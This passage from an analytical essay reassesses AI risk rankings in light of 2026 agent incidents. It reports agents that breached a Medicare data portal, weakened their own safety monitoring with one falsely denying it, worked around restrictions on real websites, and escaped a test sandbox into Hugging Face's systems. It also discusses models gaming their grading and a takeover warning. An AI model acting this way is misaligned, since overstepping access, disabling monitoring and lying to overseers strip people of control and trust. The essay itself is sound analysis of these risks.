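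De Silva said that generative AI uses a lot of energy, and that this will affect the price of agents, especially for complex tasks. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) puts the median text request to Google's Gemini at 0.24 watt-hours. An agent that made 100 such requests would use 24 watt-hours, which costs less than half a US cent at typical American prices. Agents often process much longer texts, so the true figure could be many times higher. Even so, electricity is probably a small part of what a user pays for a single task, although the total across all users is large.

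### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2025 the best-known failures of agents were a shop that lost money and a database that its owner recovered. Developers disclosed more serious incidents in 2026. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

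OpenAI also described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety monitoring around them, one of which then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

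Some researchers expect far worse. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported this the same month in *'Sock puppets'*, an account of the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for real help, and that the models are learning to game the grading. His three-year figure is a personal judgement, but the problem he describes does not depend on the date.

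Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney had already objected to talk of rogue agents in a July 2026 article for The Conversation, republished by the university as *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). The article discussed two OpenAI models that escaped a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In their view, the models were simply trying to solve the test and found security loopholes, including one in the environment meant to contain them. They blamed a "gross failure of security governance" and argued that calling the agent rogue excuses OpenAI's engineering.

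They also pointed out that a language model's internal settings do not change while it runs, and that outside software has to store the model's goal and feed it back in at every step. These points count against the idea of a machine waking up, but they do not limit the damage an agent can do while the software keeps running.

Riemer and Peter are right about responsibility, and Replit's separation of its databases is a good example of the engineering they want. But their explanation is close to Christiano's, because a model that passes a test by exploiting a loophole is doing what he fears training will encourage. He and they disagree mainly about whether developers can close loopholes as quickly as more capable models find them. Riemer and Peter wrote that the systems sometimes run "in directions we forgot to fence off", and a more capable model can go in more of those directions.

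De Silva's choice to rank job displacement first is still defensible based on the harm done so far. If AI accounts for even a tenth of the missing white-collar jobs in the Burning Glass report, that is 150,000 jobs, probably a greater loss than the direct damage from all the disclosed incidents. But a ranking of risks should also reflect harm that could happen. His ranking was reasonable in July 2025, but it is much harder to justify now that agents have broken into live systems and weakened the monitoring meant to catch them.
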